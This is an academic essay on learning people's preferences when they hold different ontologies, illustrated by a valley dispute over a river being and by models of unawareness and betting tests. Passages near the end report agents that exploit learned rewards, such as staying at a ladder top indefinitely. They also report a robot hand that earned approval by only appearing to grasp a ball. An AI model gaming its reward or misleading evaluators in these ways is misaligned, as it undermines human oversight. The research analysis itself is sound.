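Flattening is different from bias and measurement error. Suppose a form lets villagers say only whether an option would bring more water, less water or no change. A model that predicts these answers less accurately for Ben's family than for Ana's is biased, and a faulty water gauge introduces measurement error. The developer could correct both and still have no record of the being. Mushkani distinguishes bias, which concerns mistakes relative to a given set of labels, from flattening, which concerns whether those labels should have authority in the first place. Even a perfectly consistent measurement can flatten a concept if its target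 leaves out what the concept means to some people.

The term covers more than disagreement about what exists. Mushkani's definition of an ontology includes what can be measured and what counts as evidence, so two residents who recognise the same things in a street could still have their different ideas of comfort reduced to a single score.

The fourth condition also makes flattening depend partly on procedure. If two valleys used the same form and trained the same reward model, but only one gave Ben a right of appeal, only the valley without that right would meet all four conditions. That distinction is reasonable for judging whether a system is legitimate, but the two models would make the same mistakes about the dam with the rite until Ben appealed and the developer changed the form.

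### Two further cases

The evidence for flattening comes from three Montreal projects, all of which Mushkani led or took part in, and from interviews with 11 experts that helped refine the concepts. The image dataset is Case A.

Case B is a model that predicts how inclusive different groups find a street. For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 residents, trained the model on 12 people's ratings of 60 locations on 20 streets, and applied it to about 45,000 street-level photographs. Residents connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging as well as with safety and accessibility. The model received only photographs, so its predictions could come to favour streets that merely look attractive. A map of its scores would then show how attractive streets look while being labelled as a map of inclusivity. Mushkani does not rely on the model's reported accuracy, because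 pictures of the same street may have appeared in both the training and the test data.

For Case C, *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) asked 12 people from seven community groups to describe 100 Montreal scenes, half photographs and half synthetic images. Their 230 completed forms covered 30 dimensions, from physical features to personal impressions. Seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, then described the same scenes. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, and they did better on visible features than on impressions. The number of possible answers varied between questions, so no single chance level applies to these averages.

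The benchmark used Krippendorff's α to measure how much people agreed with one another. α is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On some dimensions it was negative, meaning that people disagreed more than they would have by chance. Mushkani concludes that nobody should treat those dimensions as having a correct answer. Newer models may well score higher than the seven from 2025, but a higher score on those dimensions would have no clear meaning.

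People and models also used "not applicable" differently, so the scores depend partly on how the benchmark treats that answer. In the valley, if a form asks how badly the dam would harm the being, "not applicable" is an accurate answer for Ana. But if the form offers only a scale from no harm to severe harm, she will probably choose "no harm", and the developer will not be able to tell her apart from someone who believes in the being and thinks it is safe.

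Mushkani presents the cases as illustrations of how flattening can happen, not as proof of how common it is. They come from one city, rely heavily on images, and were chosen for their relevance to the theme, which risks favouring cases that confirm it. None was designed to find people who disagree about what exists. The cases show steps at which a being like Ben's could disappear, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

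### What language models take for granted

When a language model writes the answers that people compare, its assumptions limit the options. Haghighi and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of trees from GPT-4o. They first asked for a tree, then said they were from Iran, and then made the request in Persian. Mentioning Iran gave the picture a supposedly Iranian style, but it still showed an isolated trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Someone who thinks of a tree as part of a network of roots and fungi would consider such a picture incomplete, whatever its style. The researchers also tried telling the model first that everything in the world is connected, and argue that such considerations can change what comes into view.

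In a separate exercise, the researchers put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. The questions included "What is an ontology?", "What is a human?" and which ontologies would reject the chatbot's definition of a human. All four chatbots described a human as a biological individual. None started from the view that a person is a web of relationships or a community of organisms that includes gut microbes. When they were asked what philosophical positions someone might form after memorising all of a chatbot's training text, none mentioned a non-Western philosophy.

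When asked directly, the chatbots did mention non-Western philosophies. Bard, for instance, named Taoism and the Māori concept of whakapapa. But the chatbots tended to list Western schools individually and group many others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". Haghighi and colleagues infer that the training data already contain a variety of ontologies that the chatbots rarely use by default, so adding more varied data may not be enough. A developer collecting feedback could therefore show annotators thousands of answers that never mention river spirits, even if the model can describe them.

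The researchers also examined Generative Agents, a simulation in which a language model runs 25 characters. The program chooses which memories a character uses by their relevance, recency and importance. It records only events from waking hours, so it leaves out dreams and visions, which matter greatly in some cultural traditions. This omission is part of the program's design, so changing the prompt would not fix it.

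Haghighi and colleagues asked each chatbot each question once, and they describe the exercise as a way to bring assumptions to light, not as a systematic audit. A single answer is weak evidence of what a chatbot generally assumes. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, found that small changes of wording could make ChatGPT 3.5 contradict itself. In one session it answered that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, but when asked to choose, it classified a flag as physical and not abstract. Its descriptions of its own categories were also unreliable, so they inferred the categories from how it compared things such as a monkey and a hammer. By varying their questions, they still found a fairly stable core, which included a division between living and non-living things. Repeated, indirect questions would better test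 what a current model leaves out of its answers about rivers.

### Keeping more of what people say

Several of the losses in Case A come from forcing three ratings into one label. Mushkani suggests training a separate head, a final layer that outputs a score, for each criterion. The heads can share the rest of the network, but the developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each criterion, using only the ratings on that criterion. In the valley, a head for the being's safety would separate Ben's objection from his views on water. It could also distinguish him from Cleo without anyone having to think of the rite, because she would leave that slider in the centre and use one for the undisturbed river. Someone must still decide how to weigh the scores when people in the valley choose, but people could see and dispute those weights, unlike a majority vote hidden in the training data.

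Another proposal is to train the model to predict neutral answers too. Suppose Ana and Ben judge whether building the dam or doing nothing is safer for the being. Ben marks doing nothing as safer, and Ana leaves the slider in the centre. If the developer discards neutral answers, only Ben's remains, and the model learns that everyone thinks the dam would harm the being. If the developer trains the model to predict the shares of all three answers, it learns that half the answers favour doing nothing and half are neutral. Ana's answer would still not show whether she meant "both are equal" or "this does not apply", so the form would also need a separate option for each.

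Neither change helps if the being is missing from the list of criteria. For such cases, Mushkani proposes that developers publish their reasons for choosing the categories, record the alternatives they rejected, and give the people affected a right to have the categories revised. Developers could also let people write the answer they want instead of choosing between two. The DITTO method trains a model on such answers, but Haghighi and colleagues doubt that it would reveal the assumptions about the world behind them.

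To check whether a project does these things, Mushkani proposes an audit called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, which has five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can the people affected contest the categories and measures? | Fixed labels with no stated reasons and no appeal |
| Epistemic inclusion | Which kinds of knowledge count as evidence? | Only experts framed the problem |
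| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | Consultation began after the main decisions |
| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement, neutral answers and abstentions? | A single score or majority label |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who maintains these commitments after release? | Responsibility ends at publication |

The auditor marks each dimension as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and cites the evidence. If two auditors disagree, the report records both views. Mushkani thinks projects are most likely to overstate procedural authority, because the record of a workshop shows that people spoke but not that anyone had to act on what they said. As Mushkani acknowledges, nobody has shown that independent auditors would reach similar verdicts or that using the audit improves a system.

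### Objections to opening the categories

Mushkani accepts that AI systems need categories, and considers compression legitimate when its scope is limited, its reasons are recorded, known dissent is preserved, and the people affected can appeal. This answers the objection that calling simplification a failure condemns every model, since all models have to simplify, but it leaves the developer to decide which omissions matter. The developer can probably leave out the colour of the dam. Whether they can leave out the being depends on whether it exists and, if it doesn't, on how much Ben's belief should count, and documenting the decision doesn't answer either question.

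A more practical difficulty is that a longer list of criteria is harder to use and leaves fewer ratings for each one. The Montreal annotators struggled with six criteria, and criteria with more training data generally improved more. With 35,510 comparisons and three criteria on each screen, six criteria receive about 17,800 ratings each if annotators rate everything they see. The intermediate list of 35 would have received about 3,000 each, and the original 634 concepts only about 170. Changing the list partway through also makes earlier ratings hard to compare with later ones. Mushkani replies that institutions still have to make decisions and can do so provisionally if they give public reasons, record dissent and allow for revision, and that participation should be proportionate, paid and limited in scope. The reply doesn't include a method for relating ratings made under the old and new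 categories. A developer might keep a few criteria fixed for comparison and regularly ask what the list leaves out, paying for those answers as well as for the ratings.

Openness could also let in ontologies that deny other people's standing. Some residents might judge a square unsafe because members of a marginalised group use it, and Mushkani holds that a model should not adopt that idea of safety. Pluralism therefore needs limits. Whoever excludes a claim should identify it, explain which rights or safety concerns justify excluding it, record who made the decision, preserve the dissent where that is safe, and allow an appeal. These rules work best when everyone agrees about who has standing. In the valley, Ben could argue that Ana's ontology denies the being's standing, while Ana could argue that Ben's lets an imaginary creature deprive real people of water. Someone would have to decide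 whether the being can have rights before applying the rules, and the villagers disagree about whether it exists.

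## Representing unawareness, disbelief and indifference

Suppose the developer has heard about the being and wants to record what each villager thinks of it. The obvious method is to build a pooled ontology, a single state space that contains everything any party recognises, and to give each villager probabilities and utilities over it. In the valley, the pooled ontology needs states with a being in the river and states without one. Each villager then has two numbers: p, the probability that the being exists, and h, the cost of harming it if it does. If everyone shares Ben's view of the risks to such a being, the totals are

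Dam: 2 − ph  Channel: 1 − ph/6  Nothing: 0.

Ben has p = 1 and h = 3, which gives his usual totals of −1, 0.5 and 0.

### Where the pooled ontology works and where it strains

The pooled ontology works well for someone who understands what Ben means but doubts that the being exists. Suppose Ana agrees that harming the being has a value of −3 but puts the chance that it exists at 0.3. Her totals are 1.1 for the dam and 0.85 for the channel, so she prefers the dam. If a survey team then finds tracks on the bank and she raises the probability to 0.6, her totals become 0.2 and 0.7, and she switches to the channel, which has the higher total whenever the probability is above 0.4. A developer who had recorded only her original totals could not have predicted this switch.

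Choices among the three works depend only on the product ph. A villager with p = 0.1 and h = 30 would make the same choices as Ben, so the developer needs separate evidence about p, such as a bet on whether the being exists.

If Ana is certain there is no being, the product is zero whatever h is. Decision theorists call the being's existence a null event for her, meaning that what would follow from it makes no difference to her choices. Two deniers would make the same choices from any list of options, even though one might be horrified to harm a real being and the other might not care. The developer still has to enter some value for h, with nothing in the data to guide it. The value never matters if Ana follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, because a probability of zero then stays at zero. But people who call something impossible sometimes change their minds, and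 the developer's arbitrary number would then affect the predictions.

If Ana is unaware of an event, she has no probability to report for it, so entering a zero for her would describe her behaviour as an observer sees it rather than her opinion. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, points out that nobody could sensibly claim to assign an event probability zero because they are unaware of it, since making the claim requires thinking about the event.

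The pooled ontology also requires a vocabulary that everyone can use. If Ana and Ben sort the same set of states into different groups, a developer can always form a common refinement, whose groups are the overlaps between hers and his. This only works if they start from the same states. Suppose Ben counts one living river where Ana counts water, fish and villagers. A state space with separate entries for these would already describe the valley in Ana's way, while a space with a single entry would leave out distinctions she cares about. The developer can always write down a larger space, but both villagers might reject it as a description of what they value.

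### Why a single state space rules out unawareness

Economists became interested in unawareness partly because contracts leave out events that nobody foresaw. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether a standard state space could represent a person who is unaware of a possibility. Their example is a man who hires a builder without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He doesn't know that the regulations will forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know.

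In a standard model, an event is a set of states, so "there is a being" is the set of all states with a being in the river. For each event, the modeller specifies the states in which Ana knows it and the states in which she is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues consider four conditions:

1. Plausibility: if Ana is unaware of an event, she does not know that it is true, and she does not know that she does not know.
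2. KU introspection: Ana never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. She may know that there are things she hasn't thought of, but she cannot know which they are.
3. AU introspection: if Ana is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. Necessitation: Ana knows whatever is true in every state, such as "there is a being or there isn't".

The four conditions together imply that Ana is never unaware of anything. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of the being, and let W be the event that she is unaware of it. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of W, so by plausibility she does not know that she does not know W. But by KU introspection she never knows W, so "Ana does not know W" is true in every state, and by necessitation she knows it. She would therefore both know and not know that she does not know W, which is impossible.

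Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field, puts the proof in one line. Write K(E) for the states in which Ana knows E, U(E) for those in which she is unaware of E, ¬ for "not" and Ω for the set of all states. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Necessitation credits Ana with knowing every tautology, but Dekel and colleagues show that weaker conditions cause almost as much trouble. Suppose we require only that, if Ana is aware of something, she knows obvious truths about it, such as "if there is a dam, there is a dam". Together with the other three conditions, this implies that a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation cannot count against the standard model, because anyone with real unawareness violates it, and proposes a revised model.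 Any revision that keeps the other three conditions must also give up the weaker requirement, or it will allow only total unawareness.

Economists had earlier hoped to represent unawareness by letting people overlook their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues discuss such a model, based on Sherlock Holmes, in which a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. On a quiet night Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson does not see that the silence is evidence and still considers a human intruder, a dog and no intruder all possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. However, the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" contains only one state, the quiet night, and the model implies that Watson is aware of that event, and therefore of the possibility he was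 supposed to be unaware of.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the modeller's and Ana's descriptions of how the world might be. If Ana has never thought of the being, her descriptions should not specify whether it exists. But in the standard model, every statement must be true or false in every state.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute that this rules out a single state space. They object that the proof needs the conditions to hold in every state of the model, whereas the arguments for the conditions concern only real states, those that represent situations the modeller wants to describe. Modellers usually represent someone's failure to know a thing by adding a state in which it is false. To represent that Ana does not know that she does not know W, they would add a state in which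 she does know W. That state violates KU introspection, but it serves only to specify what she fails to know and does not describe a situation that could arise. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the person is still unaware of something.

They also prove a different impossibility result, which applies even if its conditions hold only in real states. It assumes that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both parts, and that anyone aware of a negation is aware of what it negates. In a standard space, "there is a dam" and "there is a dam, and there is a being or there isn't" are the same event because they are true in the same states. If Ana is aware of the dam, she is therefore aware of the second part of that conjunction, which is the event that is always true. This is the negation of the event that is never true, so she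 is aware of that event too. The event that is never true is the same as "a contradiction holds and there is a being", so she is aware of the being after all.

Fritz and Lederman respond that "aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts needed to think about it, or being able to process it, and that two of these senses do not satisfy the assumption about conjunctions. The difference between the first two senses matters for collecting feedback. If Ana knows the stories about the river but isn't thinking of them when she compares the works, a reminder is enough. If she has no concept of such a being, someone has to explain it to her.

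### Two state spaces for one valley

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, solve the problem with several state spaces, ordered by how much each can express. Projections map each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer one that remains when the extra facts are erased. The spaces form a lattice, so any two have a least rich space above both and a richest space below both. They designed the model for economics, and their main example concerns the sale of a firm, but the model is easy to draw for the valley.

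The upper space has two states, "valley with a being" and "valley without a being". The lower space has one state, "valley", with no mention of a being. Both upper states project to it. The event that there is a being contains only the first upper state, and its negation contains only the second. The lower state belongs to neither, because nobody can state the question in the lower space. In an ordinary state space, the negation of an event contains every state outside it, so the lower state would have to belong to one or the other.

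A person is unaware of the being if all the states she considers possible lie in the lower space. Ana, who is unaware of it, considers only "valley" possible. Someone who has heard of the being but is undecided considers both upper states possible.

The impossibility proof now fails at its last step. Ana still never knows that she is unaware of the being. But "Ana does not know that she is unaware of the being" can be stated only in the upper space, so it is not true in every state of the model. Ana's possibilities lie in the lower space, so she need not know that it is true. Heifetz and colleagues prove that plausibility, both introspection conditions and the weaker form of necessitation hold in their model.

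The spaces also let the modeller represent what people think about each other. The model can specify that, in the state Ben considers possible, Ana has only the lower state "valley" in mind, so Ben can recognise that she has never thought of the being. Ana has no way to represent what worries him. If she tries to explain his vote against the dam, she can use only what is in her own space, and might conclude that he likes undisturbed rivers, as Cleo does.

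Each party can also be unaware of something the other recognises. Schipper's survey gives figures for the sale example, in which a firm is worth $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by $20, the buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20, and neither has thought of the other's possibility. The owner therefore thinks a share is worth at most $100 and the buyer thinks it is worth at least $100, so both would be content to trade at that price. The model needs four spaces: one with both possibilities, one with only the lawsuit, one with only the innovation and one with neither. Neither party could describe the space with both possibilities, just as a developer who has never heard of the being could not describe the upper space in the valley example.

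The difficulty about a common refinement remains even with several spaces. Heifetz and colleagues assume that for any two spaces, the lattice includes one at least as rich as both. The assumption is harmless for a lawsuit and an innovation, which anyone can list side by side. But if Ben believes that the villagers are part of the river, someone has to choose the vocabulary of the richest space, and the model doesn't specify how.

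Heifetz and colleagues' version also describes knowledge, and people can only know things that are true. In the valley, Ben is certain that the being exists and a denier is certain that it doesn't, so one of them must be wrong. Heifetz and colleagues also use the usual definition of unawareness, under which a person is unaware of something if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, shows that this definition misclassifies overconfident people. If the being doesn't exist, Ben doesn't know that it exists, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. The definition would therefore classify him as unaware of a being he talks about every day.

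Holliday models awareness separately from knowledge, using one set of partial possibilities, which can leave questions open, ordered by how specific they are. For example, "the valley with a being" and "the valley without a being" are both refinements of "the valley". A person is aware of an event if, for every possibility she is aware of, she is also aware of the least detailed refinements that settle the event either way. Ana is aware of "the valley" but of neither refinement, so she is unaware of the event that a being is there. Ben is aware of all three possibilities, whether or not he is right about the being. Holliday avoids the impossibility result by slightly weakening the plausibility condition. Events in his model also obey the ordinary laws of logic, which those in Heifetz and colleagues' model do not always do, so standard results about probability carry over more easily.

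The partial-state model is therefore better suited to a valley where somebody is confidently mistaken, but it does not settle how to divide the river into entities. Any two possibilities in the model either have a common refinement or are incompatible, so it would have to combine "one living river" with "water, fish and villagers" or treat them as rival claims about the facts.

### The betting test

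The separate spaces help preference learning only if they correspond to differences in behavior. Schipper's 2009 paper gives each person a probability distribution over one space in the lattice and works out how these differences would appear in choices. This version allows false beliefs, so Ben and a denier can both be certain.

The test uses null events. A being's existence is null for a person if her preferences never change when a plan is altered only in what happens if the being exists. Schipper proves that a person gives an event probability zero if and only if the event is null for her and its negation is not. She is unaware of the event if and only if both are null. The two cases cannot overlap, because nobody can give probability zero to both an event and its negation.

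His example is again the sale of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under the first contract, the buyer ends up with 80 with a lawsuit and 100 without. Under the second, the seller bears the cost and the buyer has 100 either way. Under the third, the seller bears the cost but receives compensation if there is no lawsuit, so the buyer has 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers both to the third. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit is indifferent among all three.

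In the valley, the developer could offer two bets, one that pays 10 if the being exists and one that pays 10 if it does not. Assume that the villagers value money in proportion to its amount, and value it equally whether or not the being exists. The table shows the most each villager would pay for each bet.

| Villager | Bet on the being | Bet against the being | First choice of works |
|---|---|---|---|
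| Ben (p = 1, h = 3) | 10 | 0 | Channel |
| Believer at 90% (h = 3) | 9 | 1 | Channel |
| Doubter at 30% (h = 3) | 3 | 7 | Dam |
| Denier | 0 | 10 | Dam |
| Unaware villager | 0 | 0 | Dam |
| Indifferent believer (p = 1, h = 0) | 10 | 0 | Dam |

Anyone who has a probability offers prices that add up to 10. The unaware villager's prices add up to 0, because she evaluates both bets in the lower space, where neither pays anything. She would even value the two bets together at 0, although together they guarantee a payment of 10. Schipper has in mind clauses in the fine print of a long contract that the buyer doesn't take in. The villager's valuation would seem strange if we imagined her reading the offer.

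The indifferent believer bets exactly as Ben does, so the developer also has to look at the ranking of the works, where the indifferent believer puts the dam first. For anyone whose p is positive, the bets and the ranking together determine h, the weight that the person gives to harm. The 90% believer's choices among the works imply that ph is 2.7, and the bets imply that p is 0.9, so h must be 3. For the denier, ph and p are both zero, so h can't be determined.

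The bets would also distinguish Ben from Cleo, even though the two make the same choices among the three works. If Cleo has heard of the being and rejects the idea, she will pay 0 for the first bet and 10 for the second, while Ben will pay the reverse.

### Two faults in the test

The developer cannot offer the bets without mentioning the being. A villager who had never thought of it therefore becomes aware of it before she names a price. Schipper recognises this problem and suggests that an observer might still detect earlier unawareness from an inconsistency in someone's choices.

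Suppose Ana chooses the dam over the channel. The developer then offers her the channel or "leaving the river to the being", and this description makes her aware of the being. If she comes to share all of Ben's views, she will value the channel at 0.5, leaving the river alone at 0, and the dam at −1. She will then choose the channel over leaving the river alone, and later choose leaving the river alone over the dam. Together with her first choice, these form a cycle. If the developer repeats the first question, she will now choose the channel, and the cycle will not recur.

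A cycle of this kind suggests that Ana was unaware of something, but the developer could not identify what without further assumptions. If she heard about the being and immediately dismissed it, her ranking would stay the same, so there would also be no cycle. What probability she should give the being once she has heard of it is a separate question about belief revision.

Testing the whole theory would be even harder. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, notes that an experimenter would need to observe the same person aware of one event but not another, and then the other way round, which would require making people unaware again. He finds it more natural to interpret the preferences in his model as beliefs that the modeller, or another person, holds about how someone would choose. On that interpretation, the betting test defines "unaware" precisely, but a developer could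 seldom use it to classify real annotators.

The second fault is that the test only works if the bets can be settled. If the being is a rare animal, a survey might find it. If it is a spirit, the villagers may not agree on any observation that would decide the matter, and a bet that can never pay out is worth nothing, however certain the buyer is. Ben and the denier would both pay 0 for each bet, and anyone who applied the test mechanically would conclude that both were unaware of the being they had been arguing about. Schipper's 2009 paper mentions a related difficulty: theorists often rely on preferences conditional on events that nobody can verify, and no experiment can test those preferences directly.

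The developer could appoint a judge, but the prices would then measure what people expect the judge to decide. If a council of elders settled the bet, a denier who expected them to confirm the being's existence would pay nearly 10 for the bet that it exists. Even when the bet is about an animal, a deadline changes what the prices measure. Suppose the 90% believer thinks that a one-year survey would have an even chance of finding the animal if it exists. A bet that the survey will find it is then worth only 4.5 to this villager, and the opposite bet is worth 5.5. A developer who treated these prices as beliefs about whether the animal exists would infer that the villager thinks the probability is 45%.

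Some people who are aware of a being may also pay nothing for either side of the bet, because they consider the being sacred and refuse to bet on it, or because they distrust whoever offers the bet.

### Asking what would follow if the being existed

The developer could ask the denier, "If there were a being, how bad would it be to harm it?" The answer would give h, which cannot be inferred from a denier's choices. Suppose one denier says 3 and another says 0. They choose alike now, but if new evidence led both to put the probability at 0.6, the first would switch to the channel and the second would still want the dam. The answer would also show whether a denier disagrees with Ben only about what exists or also about values.

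The developer has no check on the answer. A denier loses nothing by saying 3 to be polite, or 0 to make sure the dam goes ahead. The developer could make the question matter by asking the villagers to vote now on what to do with the dam if a survey finds the being, and promising to follow the result. That gives a villager who puts the chance of a find at 1% some reason to answer honestly, but not one who puts it at zero, because the event is null for her and she doesn't expect the vote to affect anything.

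The denier also has to imagine the right being. Ana might picture an otter and put the harm at 0.5, while Ben means an ancestor who protects the valley. To get a comparable answer, the developer would have to describe the being in enough detail for Ana to understand why Ben puts the harm at 3, but a vivid description might influence her answer.

The answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show how likely someone thinks the hypothetical is. If Ana says that harming the being would be a loss of 3 if it existed, the developer still doesn't know whether she thinks it exists, and a system that subtracted 3 from her total for the dam would treat her as if she did. Where no bet on the being's existence can be settled, the developer could ask her how likely she thinks it is to exist, but couldn't check that answer either.

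If Ana was unaware, the question does not recover a preference she already had. Schipper makes a similar point about knowledge in his survey. Some theorists describe "implicit knowledge" as what a person would know if she were aware of something, and he objects that becoming aware of it may also change her information. Her values may change too. In his 2009 paper, Schipper lets a person's utilities differ between levels of awareness, and he thinks that in reality they would stay the same only in rather special cases. Once Ana has heard of the being, she might value the water itself differently, so the developer should ask her about the water again rather than just subtract an amount for the being from her old total.

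When people divide the world differently, it may be unclear what to ask them. Ana can imagine adding a being to the valley as she knows it. But someone who believes that the villagers and the river are one living thing would have to imagine them as separate before saying how bad it would be to harm the river alone. The answer would be a value for something in Ana's ontology, and the harm that person objects to would still be missing from the data.

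## Inferring each party's world model together with its values

A developer will ask directly about the being only if they already suspect that it matters. A more general approach is to treat everything a villager chooses, predicts or explains as evidence about the villager's state space, beliefs and utilities. The developer then looks for combinations of all three that make the evidence probable, instead of fitting a score to each option.

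### Three unknowns in one likelihood

Write S for a villager's state space, b(s | a) for the probability the villager gives to state s if option a goes ahead, and u(s) for the utility of that state. The villager's total for the option is

U(a) = Σ b(s | a) · u(s), summed over the states s in S,

and the villager prefers a to a′ with probability σ(U(a) − U(a′)). If the different kinds of answer are independent of one another given the three unknowns, Bayes' rule gives

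P(S, b, u | data) ∝ P(S, b, u) × P(choices | S, b, u) × P(predictions | S, b) × P(explanations | S, b, u).

The first factor on the right is the developer's prior, or how plausible each combination was before any data. The factor for choices depends on beliefs and utilities only through the totals, so Ben and Cleo look the same on the three original works. The factor for predictions doesn't contain u, so predictions can reveal beliefs separately from values, as long as people don't adjust their predictions to influence the decision.

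For example, suppose Ben believes that harming the being would dry up a spring that nobody uses. Everyone agrees that the spring has a 10% chance of drying up anyway. The table compares Ben and Cleo with a cautious believer, who thinks the being has a 0.1 chance of existing, assigns a disutility of 30 to harming it, and otherwise agrees with Ben.

| Question | Ben | Cautious believer | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
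| Dam over channel | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dam with rite over nothing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Chance that the spring dries up after a dam | 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| Reason for opposing the dam | It would harm the being | It might harm a being | It would disturb the river |

The question about the rite separates Ben and the cautious believer from Cleo, but not from each other. If the developer starts with even odds between Ben's world model and Cleo's, about four independent answers from Ben would typically bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of his. The prediction about the spring separates Ben from the cautious believer.

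Explanations are the most direct evidence about each party's state space, because Ben mentions something that Cleo's state space doesn't contain. They are also the hardest evidence to put into the formula, because the developer would need to know how often people who believe in a being mention it when asked for a reason. Some of them may prefer not to discuss it with a stranger.

The developer also needs to include a state space that contains a being among the candidates. Without one, the learner could still fit Ben's answers by supposing that he dislikes dams and likes rites. But it would then predict that he wants a rite even if nobody builds anything, and he doesn't. The learner could suppose instead that he likes rites only next to dams, but each new option would need another special preference, whereas adding the being would explain his answers about all of them.

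### When a means looks like an end

Ben opposes the dam only because of what it would do to the being, so stopping it is a means to an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a learner confuses the two. They begin with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

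Their main example has three states. An agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 at an instrumental goal and a large reward M at a terminal goal. When it tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal only with a small probability ε. From there it can stay, or it can move on to the terminal goal and then return to the common state. The best policy is always to move, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

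The value of a state includes the rewards that follow it as well as its own reward. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy earns about 1.1 per step. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. If a learner mistakes these values for rewards, staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 16.8 per step, while moving through all three states appears to earn only 2.1. An agent trained on the learned reward would stay at the instrumental goal and actually earn −1 per step.

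Partly confusing reward with value can have the same result. Marklund and colleagues consider learned rewards that are equivalent to (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed positive lower bound on β, the learned reward leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a β of 0.13 is enough.

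Another of their theorems shows how ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. People compare single steps from the same starting state, and they take into account the value of the state each step leads to. The learner assumes they consider only immediate rewards. If it fits the standard logistic model to unlimited data in which the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer sequences of steps, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

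The theorem holds for any V, though Marklund and colleagues apply it to values that are correct for the environment. It applies to Ben if V is the value of each state according to his world model. If the learner's states are the dam, the channel and nothing, it will learn rewards of −1, 0.5 and 0 for them, up to a constant. These rewards turn Ben's concern for the being into a dislike of dams, so an agent trained on them could avoid the dam even after a rite that Ben believes has made it safe, and would have no reason to avoid draining the pool where the being lives.

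A single vote on the dam lacks the two features that Marklund and colleagues say made the three-state example go so badly. In that example, the agent can't often revisit the states with high rewards, but it can easily revisit others that have high value and poor rewards. They find the same pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Something similar could happen in the valley if a system managed the river for years. If Ben voted for patrols because they protect the being, the system might learn to value patrols and keep running them even after the being had left.

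A learner that models people as anticipating the future still might not recover Ben's ends. It could try to subtract from each state's value the part that comes from later events. But if its own model contains no being, no later event in that model will explain Ben's loss of 3, and the learner will attribute the whole loss to the dam itself.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes including the person's beliefs in the model. In one motivating case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded. A developer who knew about this mistaken belief could conclude that the evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and reward actual grasping from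 then on.

Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features. Let λ be how strongly each feature is really present, ε how strongly the person believes it is present, and R how much the person values each one. Then

feedback = ε · R, and true value = λ · R,

where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. The developer uses the feedback to work out R, then applies R to the true features. This requires knowing λ and ε in advance.

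In the valley, take the features to be water, disturbance of the river and harm to the being, with weights w, d and h. Ben believes their strengths are (2, 1, 1) for the dam and (1, 1/6, 1/6) for the channel. If he reports his totals as numbers, the developer has two equations:

2w + d + h = −1

w + d/6 + h/6 = 0.5

These give w = 1 and d + h = −3, but they don't determine how the −3 is divided between disturbance and harm. The dam with the rite has strengths (2, 1, 0) for Ben and a total of 2, which adds the equation 2w + d = 2. So d is 0 and h is −3.

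The ambiguity left by the first two equations would be harmless if every outcome disturbed the river and harmed the being to the same degree, since only the sum of the weights would then matter. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true value of every outcome if and only if every change in R that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves all the true values unchanged. This is the case whenever the true features of every outcome are a weighted sum of the features that the person believes are in the examples.

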